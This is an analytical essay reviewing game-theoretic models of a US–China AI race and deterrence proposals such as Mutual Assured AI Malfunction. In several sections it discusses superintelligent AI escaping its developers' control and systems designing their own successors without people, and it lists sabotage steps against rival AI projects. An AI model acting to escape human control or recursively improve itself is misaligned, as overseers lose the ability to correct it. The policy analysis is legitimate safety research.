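The first step lowers the value of a race between the two sides, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Alignment research could prevent an AI takeover, but it would not by itself stop a preventive war or the misuse of an obedient AI. Racing also undermines the research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and finding a danger does little good if the developer can't risk falling behind by stopping.

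The second step lowers the value of racing alone, because a decisive advantage may not follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But in the last column, racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. Restraint becomes the better choice only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone.

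They have some reasons to think it is. Cooperation could bring benefits such as shared safety techniques, and their argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers. They also allow that human extinction may be so much worse than a rival's victory that even a lone refusal to race could be the better choice. Their other main argument is that a country's decision affects its rival's, since an American race would convince China that it had to race too. They consider it unrealistic to be certain that an opponent will race whatever happens, so they take no position on what to do in that case, though advocates who think China will race anyway rely on it.

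### A race without a finish line

Some critics think the idea of a single race is misleading. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, builds on earlier work that divides national competition into five contests. Countries compete to develop AGI, to use AI throughout their economies, to supply the rest of the world with AI, and to apply it in their armed forces and intelligence services. The fifth contest is to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another.

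Jackson expects even the developer of a transformative AI to gain its benefits over years, minus losses from accidents and disruption. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. One adopts it at once but loses 40 a year to accidents. The other waits two years to prepare and then loses only 10 a year. The careful country catches up after six years, when each has gained a total of 360, and is ahead from then on.

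Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that military competition in AI has no finish line unless one side permanently disables the other. That fits a world in which AI spreads and improves like other technologies, but it is less convincing as a reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a superintelligence strong enough to disable a rival permanently. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone can align it would be reckless. Their objection to racing then depends on the problem of control rather than the absence of a finish line. In Jackson's example, too, the careful country wins only if the first country leaves it alone for six years.

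### Having an advantage and seeming to have one

A state can have a decisive advantage and not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but its leaders did not attack the Soviet Union to keep their monopoly. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to their reluctance to start another war and to their belief that the public would not tolerate it. Leaders with a superintelligence might be bolder, particularly if they thought a rival was about to build its own.

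A state can also appear close to an advantage that it never gains. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Weisiger thinks the first-mover advantage would be fairly small, and that the military pursuit of AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe the advantage is large. On this view, exaggerated claims about superintelligence are dangerous because they might lead a government to attack first for fear of losing a nuclear deterrent that was never at risk.

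Rivals can also fail to notice a real advantage. If a government secretly learned to find every enemy launcher, its rivals would have no reason to concede anything until it revealed this ability, and revealing it would prompt them to move the launchers. The government could not be sure of its advantage either, since the only full test would be a nuclear attack.

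## Do the incentives force a race?

A government that believes a decisive lead is possible, rightly or not, still has to decide whether to race for it. People who think it has no choice usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier tables, changing a single payoff turned that game into a coordination game, where mutual restraint can hold, so it matters where the payoffs come from. Formal models derive them from quantities that people can at least argue about, such as the size of the lead, the hostility between the rivals and the harm from losing control.

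### How much safety a lead can buy

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

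A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is the probability that its AI would succeed. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the follower would gain by undercutting it. The leader has no reason to be less safe, because it already wins at this level.

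With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the leader's safety level to 0.4 and cuts the risk to 60%. The follower never wins in this model, but its willingness to risk disaster determines how careful the leader can be.

The value of *e* depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on how hostile the rivals are. Suppose a state values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0 and human extinction at −9. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for its own success, its rival's success is worth 0.9, so *e* is only 0.1. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 could then take every precaution without tempting the follower to win by taking fewer. Rivals who detest each other may still be careful if both think a disaster would be far worse than defeat.

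### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
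|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Teams that know only their own capability take the greatest risks when it is low. If every team knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a narrow advantage can take few precautions without losing its lead. A team that knows no one's capability cannot tell whether it is weak or in a close race, so it has less reason to take risks.

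More competitors usually increase the risk. With μ and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% when no team knows any team's capability, and from 67% to 83% in the other two cases. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field.

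In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a higher score brings victory. A state that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 88% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

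Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners improves the odds of winning by less. It also changes the conclusion about openness. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is high, the race is more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, if *m* is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close have less to gain from a small cut in safety. Complete ignorance is still never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability.

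One of their historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows that a state can race because it wrongly believes its rival is ahead, but it is weaker evidence that racing states neglect safety.

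Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as developers become more certain of how to build the technology. When early estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists were still publishing their results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States spent heavily on the project. If scaling laws make AI progress similarly predictable, the AI race may be most dangerous near its end.

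### When acceleration pays

Both of these models assume a race and examine how carefully the competitors will run it. The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask whether countries will race at all. Two countries each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the second receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

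A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. Being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second, so the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c* and a coordination game if it is smaller than *c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to a country at three levels of *c*.

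| Country | Rival | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 6.6 | 4.6 | −12.4 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 | −15.6 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5.0 | 3.0 | −14.0 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When *c* is 3 or 20, it is better only if the rival accelerates, even though at 20 a race would be a disaster for both. Once the rival accelerates, a country suffers the full loss whether or not it accelerates too, so holding back gives up its even chance of winning without making it any safer. In this model, holding back is therefore never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large *c* is.

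A higher cost, *c*, does lower the confidence a country needs in its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is better when *pc* is greater than 1.6. It needs to be 53% confident when *c* is 3, but only 8% when *c* is 20.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might create more danger than one. If a second racer adds more than 1.6 to the harm, a country does best to hold back even when its rival is racing. Their result about racing rivals therefore depends on assuming that a second racer adds no danger.

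### Repeated decisions

Countries can revise their plans as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated game. AGI may arrive in any round. If it doesn't, both countries earn an interim return on the AI they have and then choose again. One strategy, known as a grim trigger, is to keep to the baseline until the other country accelerates, then accelerate permanently.

This threat can sustain restraint even when the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier numbers and *c* = 1, assume for now that interim returns are the same at either pace. A country that cheats improves its odds only until its rival responds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving before then, the improvement is worth 0.16 on average. But cheating also starts a race that lowers the country's payoff by 1 when AGI arrives, so the country does better to keep the agreement. If the chance is 80%, the improvement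 is worth 1.28, more than the loss from the race, and the country does better to cheat.

A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and react, so agreements are easier to keep when AGI seems distant and detection is quick. The analysis also partly supports Aschenbrenner's worry about secret programmes, because a threat to retaliate doesn't deter cheating that nobody would detect.

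Interim returns can make an agreement fail. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the countries can expect about nine rounds of ordinary AI business first. If accelerating earns a country just 0.1 more per round, whether or not its rival also accelerates, the agreement in the example fails. Faster development usually brings better products, so commerce alone may give countries enough reason to accelerate, even if they expect to gain little from having AGI first.

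### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's self-interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and another is Leonard Dung, co-author of the earlier case against racing. Their model has five variables:

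- Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence. Both sides bear it, and it can be greater than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more luck matters.
- *s* is safety. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. The authors base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

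If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races alone gives up 0.15 of safety, which improves its chance of winning as much as a 0.15 rise in capability would. When the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, that chance rises from 50% to 82%.

Suppose also that *W* is 1, so losing safely is worth nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Racing against a paused rival is worth 0.82(0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. (RAND's threshold was also 1.6, by coincidence.) Against a racing rival, pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.82(0.15*C*) and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better once *C* exceeds about 8.9.

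| State | Rival | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

Roussel and colleagues call the *C* = 1 column "preemption" because racing is the only stable outcome. With these numbers, it is also a prisoner's dilemma. The *C* = 4 column is the "trust" world, a coordination game. In the last column, "safe harmony", each side pauses no matter what the other does.

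A fourth world, "subversion", can occur when one side is ahead. With Δ at 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both pause. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader accepts this because it still wins 62% of the time and no longer risks losing control of its own system. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. If *C* is above 3.6, the follower pauses too, and mutual pausing is the only stable outcome. Equally matched sides would need a *C* of 8.9 to reach that outcome, so a lead makes restraint easier here, as Armstrong and colleagues also found.

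The thresholds also depend on how much the winner gains and how much luck is involved. These figures are for two equally capable states:

| | A mutual pause is stable above | Each side pauses regardless above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, stresses that it is not predicting a pause. In its view, current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. It argues that this could change if governments came to expect greater harm from losing control, and that nobody should dismiss a moratorium as irrational in principle.

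### What it means to pause

Unlike Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues find that restraint can be the best reply to a racing rival, because a state in their model can reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival does not. Only the winner's safety matters, and a paused state still has some chance of winning. Between equals with σ at 0.1, that chance is 18%, so pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This small reduction is worth having if the catastrophe is bad enough.

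In this model, a state that pauses therefore keeps working towards superintelligence, only more carefully, and runs no risk if it wins. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The model also assumes that somebody knows how to build a perfectly safe superintelligence, which advocates of a halt doubt.

The result changes if a pause means that a state that halts cannot win, so that a rival racing alone is certain to finish first. With *W* at 1 and the same 15% risk, halting against a racer is worth −0.15*C*, while racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is, so the safe-harmony world disappears and the result is the same as RAND's.

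A joint halt can still be stable. If it is worth 0.5 to each state, neither gains by racing alone once *C* exceeds about 2.3. If they value it at only 0.2, because they would miss the benefits of superintelligence, *C* must exceed 4.3. But because each state should race if it expects the other to, a lasting halt requires the states to trust each other, which careful development might not require.

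States could also choose something between pausing and taking a 15% risk. Suppose a state took a 1% risk in return for a proportionally smaller boost. Its chance of beating a paused rival would rise from 50% to 52.5%. This is a larger gain per point of risk than it would get from the full 15%, because the boost has diminishing returns. Neither state would be tempted to take the 1% risk once *C* exceeded about 3.8, compared with 1.6 for the 15% risk. If *C* is between those figures, two states might keep an agreement not to race recklessly while both still made small cuts to safety. Each government would also find such small cuts harder to detect in its rival.

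Allowing *C* to exceed 1 departs less from Armstrong and colleagues' model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. On the older model's scale, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), so a very high *C* means very low enmity. The main differences are that the newer model includes luck and allows only two levels of safety.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A model of AI competition can easily produce a prisoner's dilemma if it leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a country that slows down to improve safety must become less secure if its rival continues. Because the measure has no term for loss of control, even certain extinction would not deter a country in the model from racing. The measure may describe how some governments think, but it cannot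 show that racing is in their interest.

A LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the risk of losing control back into the payoffs. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A side that builds it alone gets a benefit if it keeps control and suffers a loss if it doesn't. The game is a coordination game when the chance of losing control is greater than the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the loss. That threshold is 10% if the loss is nine times as large as the benefit, and 1% if it is 99 times as large.

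The harm from a rival's victory does not appear in that formula. A state that expects its rival to hold back does not have to worry about the rival winning, so fear of defeat, however great, cannot turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is a strong reply to people who think China's ambitions are enough to force a race. But fear of defeat does affect how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good. A state should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing to the rival is twice as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 55% confident.

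A commenter on the post objected that the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm of doom. Someone who expects a friendly superintelligence to defeat ageing, or to put the resources of the universe to good use, could reasonably think so. If the benefit and the harm are equal, the game is a coordination game only when the chance of losing control exceeds 50%.

Other writers have reached the same conclusion. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the race a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that even a selfish actor does not clearly benefit from going fast. If developers race because they misjudge their own interests, an accurate account of the risk might persuade them to stop, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma it would make no difference.

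### After the race has started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very big shared danger would not stop a race that is already under way, though many people expect it would. In the paper's model, two players watch the value of AGI change over time and choose when to deploy it. Each wants to move just before the other, so the first deployment comes when leading and following are equally attractive. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, so the harm cancels out when they compare leading with following.

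By contrast, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile rises with the severity of a catastrophe. Tan calls the range between the two values a "suicide region", in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe widens this region and deters no one. Tan expects the race to continue even after a serious accident, because the winner would still take almost everything.

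The RAND table shows the same cancellation in its last two rows, where each increase in *c* lowers both payoffs equally. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues study countries that can still choose whether to start a race, while he assumes that the opponent is already racing. His conclusion is therefore weaker if one side can persuade the other to slow down, and also if the second player would keep a reasonable share of the benefits. He proposes two remedies, sharing the prize and making developers liable for catastrophes, although he accepts that nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

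*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes closing the suicide region with a voluntary scheme. Participants would contribute part of what they stand to gain from the race, and the money would speed up safety research. But a developer that expects to win everything has little reason to join.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about a race between two firms. In their model, each firm can see what the other is doing and can slow down, stop or resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find for equally advanced firms. If the danger is high, only "pacing" can be stable, which means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety. At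 intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can be stable.

Danger deters these firms because the leader can reduce it. If the leader stops, the frontier stops too, and safety research catches up. Suppose profits at both firms would grow by 20% a year in a race, and safety research moves at half the racing speed. Pacing development to match safety research would then cut profit growth to 10%. Both firms would prefer pacing if the yearly risk of disaster in a race were above 10%, but at 5% both would rather race. This threshold is very high because the calculation counts only the profits the firms would lose.

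Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheater can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to see how close the race is. Firms that can react over time can also use it to detect cheating.

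### Players who disagree

All three main models assume that the players agree about the danger. If they disagree, one confident player can rule out mutual restraint, as in the earlier two-by-two game. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the more worried side sometimes holds back even though the other races. For example, if two equally capable states face the original values of *W* and σ, but one puts *C* at 1 and the other at 10, the first races, the second pauses, and the less worried state wins 82% of the time.

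Treating a state as a single player is also a strong simplification. As Roussel and colleagues point out, a US government has to think about the next presidential election, which may lead it to favour quick results over long-term safety. A company's chief executive might gain a fortune from coming first but would bear only a tiny part of the resulting harm. Even two governments that wanted to hold back could end up in a race if they could not restrain their own companies.

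Restraint is usually harder with more than two competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories and finds that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

Most of these models also assume that the race ends when one side wins, so the loser's AI does no harm. But the loser might finish its own rushed system later. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a case in which overall safety is a weighted average of the two sides' precautions. Each state's own precautions then count for less, so it takes fewer of them. With maximum enmity, equal weights and no information about capabilities, states choose only half as much safety as they do when only the winner's precautions count.

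A second system might instead add to the danger. If two rushed systems each had an independent 15% chance of escaping control, building both would carry a 28% risk that at least one escaped. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this would lower the point at which equally capable states pause regardless of each other from a *C* of 8.9 to about 1.6. An author's reply in the comments on the LessWrong post makes a similar point, that mutual pausing may become the only equilibrium if the loser's AI can also cause doom. This picture is more plausible than a weighted average if any single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, but less plausible if the winner would use its own superintelligence to stop the loser from building one.

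Finally, states in these models can only go faster or slower. A state that wants to pause but expects its rival to race has reason to try to slow the rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the choices open to the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring both countries the most economic growth, but in the basic version of the game, each sabotages the other in equilibrium.

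## Would a rival attack rather than lose the race?

In Root's game, the United States and China sabotage each other to slow the race. A state that expects its rival to win might go further and attack the rival's data centres. The leader therefore faces more danger as it nears superintelligence, because the follower has less time left to attack effectively.

### What the follower has to weigh

The leader might offer the kind of deal Aschenbrenner proposes, promising to leave the follower alone and share the benefits of superintelligence. The follower would almost certainly prefer this to a war between nuclear powers, but it could not rely on the promise because of the commitment problem. The two sides may also disagree about how near the danger is. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is. Better information would calm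 a follower that had overestimated its rival, but it would alarm one that had underestimated it.

Suppose a follower thinks that if it waits, its rival will dominate it with probability *q*. An attack would remove a share *s* of that risk but cause the follower harm *c*, measured as a fraction of the harm from domination. Attacking is worthwhile when *qs* is greater than *c*. The numbers in the table are invented.

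| Follower's option | *q* | *s* | Benefit (*qs*) | Cost (*c*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike, domination likely | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.50 | Attack |
| Missile strike, domination doubtful | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.50 | Wait |
| Missile strike that mostly causes delay | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | Wait |
| Covert sabotage, domination doubtful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Sabotage |

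Before starting a war, a government has to be confident that it is in grave danger and that bombing would remove most of the danger. It needs far less confidence to try covert sabotage, because sabotage has so little downside that a small chance of success can justify it.

### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. It also assumes that governments act rationally, understand this, and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants both assumptions and argues that they make a race extremely dangerous in three ways.

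The race could start a war. If an American project would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, China's leaders might see a limited attack on data centres and chip factories as less dangerous than waiting. They could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the United States, which also wants to avoid a nuclear war, would limit its response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

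They see only three ways for the leader to avoid the risk of attack, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but construction, electricity use, chip supplies and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rivals might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that the leader would have no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack. Moving the project to one secure site would also make it easier to destroy.

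A race could also end in loss of control. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's. To gain such a lead, it would have to surpass all other AI systems before anyone could respond, and progress that fast would leave very little time to develop new methods of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely, and would do more harm, if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of racing expect. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

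Even if the operators kept control of the system, the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. Whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign powers, which would make a coup much easier. Secrecy and haste would leave the public little chance to set limits beforehand.

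Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will too.

Another example in the same paper gives a much higher figure for the trust required. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it counts a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, it should build, since building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance. It should hold back only if it is more than 90% confident that China will do the same. The two figures differ because the second example leaves out the dangers of war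 and concentrated power. States that all prefer mutual restraint could therefore need very little trust or a great deal, depending on how seriously they take those dangers.

A government can have reason to race without being certain that superintelligence brings military dominance. If it saw a 20% chance of dominance, it might spend heavily to be first, while a rival with the same estimate would hardly risk nuclear war over it. The trap therefore applies most strongly to people as confident as Aschenbrenner. Katzke and Futerman partly allow for this by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology, which they do not oppose. Abraham and colleagues raise a second objection. In their model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever acceleration adds only a little risk. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the assumptions behind the race make the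 added risk large.

They also expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because the prospect of war might be enough to deter cheating. If so, peace would depend partly on the threat of the attacks they want to prevent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using that threat deliberately. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance or escaping its owner's control. If every government expects this, none has much reason to pursue dominance this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), and believe it already describes the position of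 the leading AI powers.

The attacks form an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side chances to back down.

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and spies on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals models, quietly spoils training runs, makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deletes code, openly hacks data centres or their power plants |
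| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants with weapons |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets unrelated to AI |

The threat works only if governments can see rival projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, because a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would let a government spy on most AI companies.

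The projects must also be vulnerable to attack. No existing defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies could also sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation.

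Each side also needs to know what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "intelligence recursion" as the main red line, meaning that AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. States should explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one project for the start of a general war. Inspections could separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and building large data centres in remote areas would keep attacks on them away from cities.

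Finally, the threat must be credible, meaning rivals believe a state is able and willing to carry it out. Cyberattacks help because they are less risky than missile strikes. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not notice the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will buy time and give states a reason to accept inspections, but they do not intend it to last for decades.

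### Would sabotage deter anyone?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives its author's views and not those of the whole institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence to work. Three concern the red line. Reaching the forbidden goal must require crossing it, and other states must be able to communicate it and monitor it. Two more are that those states are able and willing to respond. The last two are that the threatened harm exceeds what the other side hopes to gain, and that the other side takes harms and benefits into account.

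The red line is the weakest part. A recursion would begin very close to the danger, leaving little time to detect it and respond. There may also be no clear moment when it begins, because AI already assists researchers and will take over their work a little at a time. Each step could be too small to justify an attack. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign spy agency would have even more trouble judging a model's abilities. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

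Inspections would help, but the MIRI essay argues that the case for them is circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that by most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. The comparison is only partly helpful, because everyone would know if the power grid went down, whereas a recursion would start inside a company and might at first look like ordinary work.

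The other main doubt is whether sabotage can stop a project or only delay it. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can return to the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the MIRI author often saw the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other continually, which slowed both but stopped neither.

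Researchers at RAND raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project for fear of sabotage loses much the same thing as a state that continues and is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10, success is worth 100, and saboteurs have an 80% chance of stopping it. The project is still worth 10 on average, so a state would go ahead. Sabotage alone deters it only if the chance of stopping the project exceeds 90%. If the saboteurs also inflicted a punishment worth 15 whenever they succeeded, the project would lose 2 on average. But punishment means attacking things other than the project, which invites the escalation that MAIM is meant to prevent. Risk-averse leaders might give up sooner than these averages suggest.

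Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy can help even if a rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, other states would learn something about its intentions. These benefits would be real, but slowing and watching a race is much less than deterring one.

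Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, is more worried that the threats would cause a war. The RAND critique says they would probably lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side gained by striking first because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, each side promises to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence about a rival's software.

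Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They regard a bid for total dominance as the act of aggression, and sabotaging it as self-defence. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even without a written doctrine. But a declared policy could still make matters worse, because military planners would prepare the attacks in advance and each side would know the other had done so.

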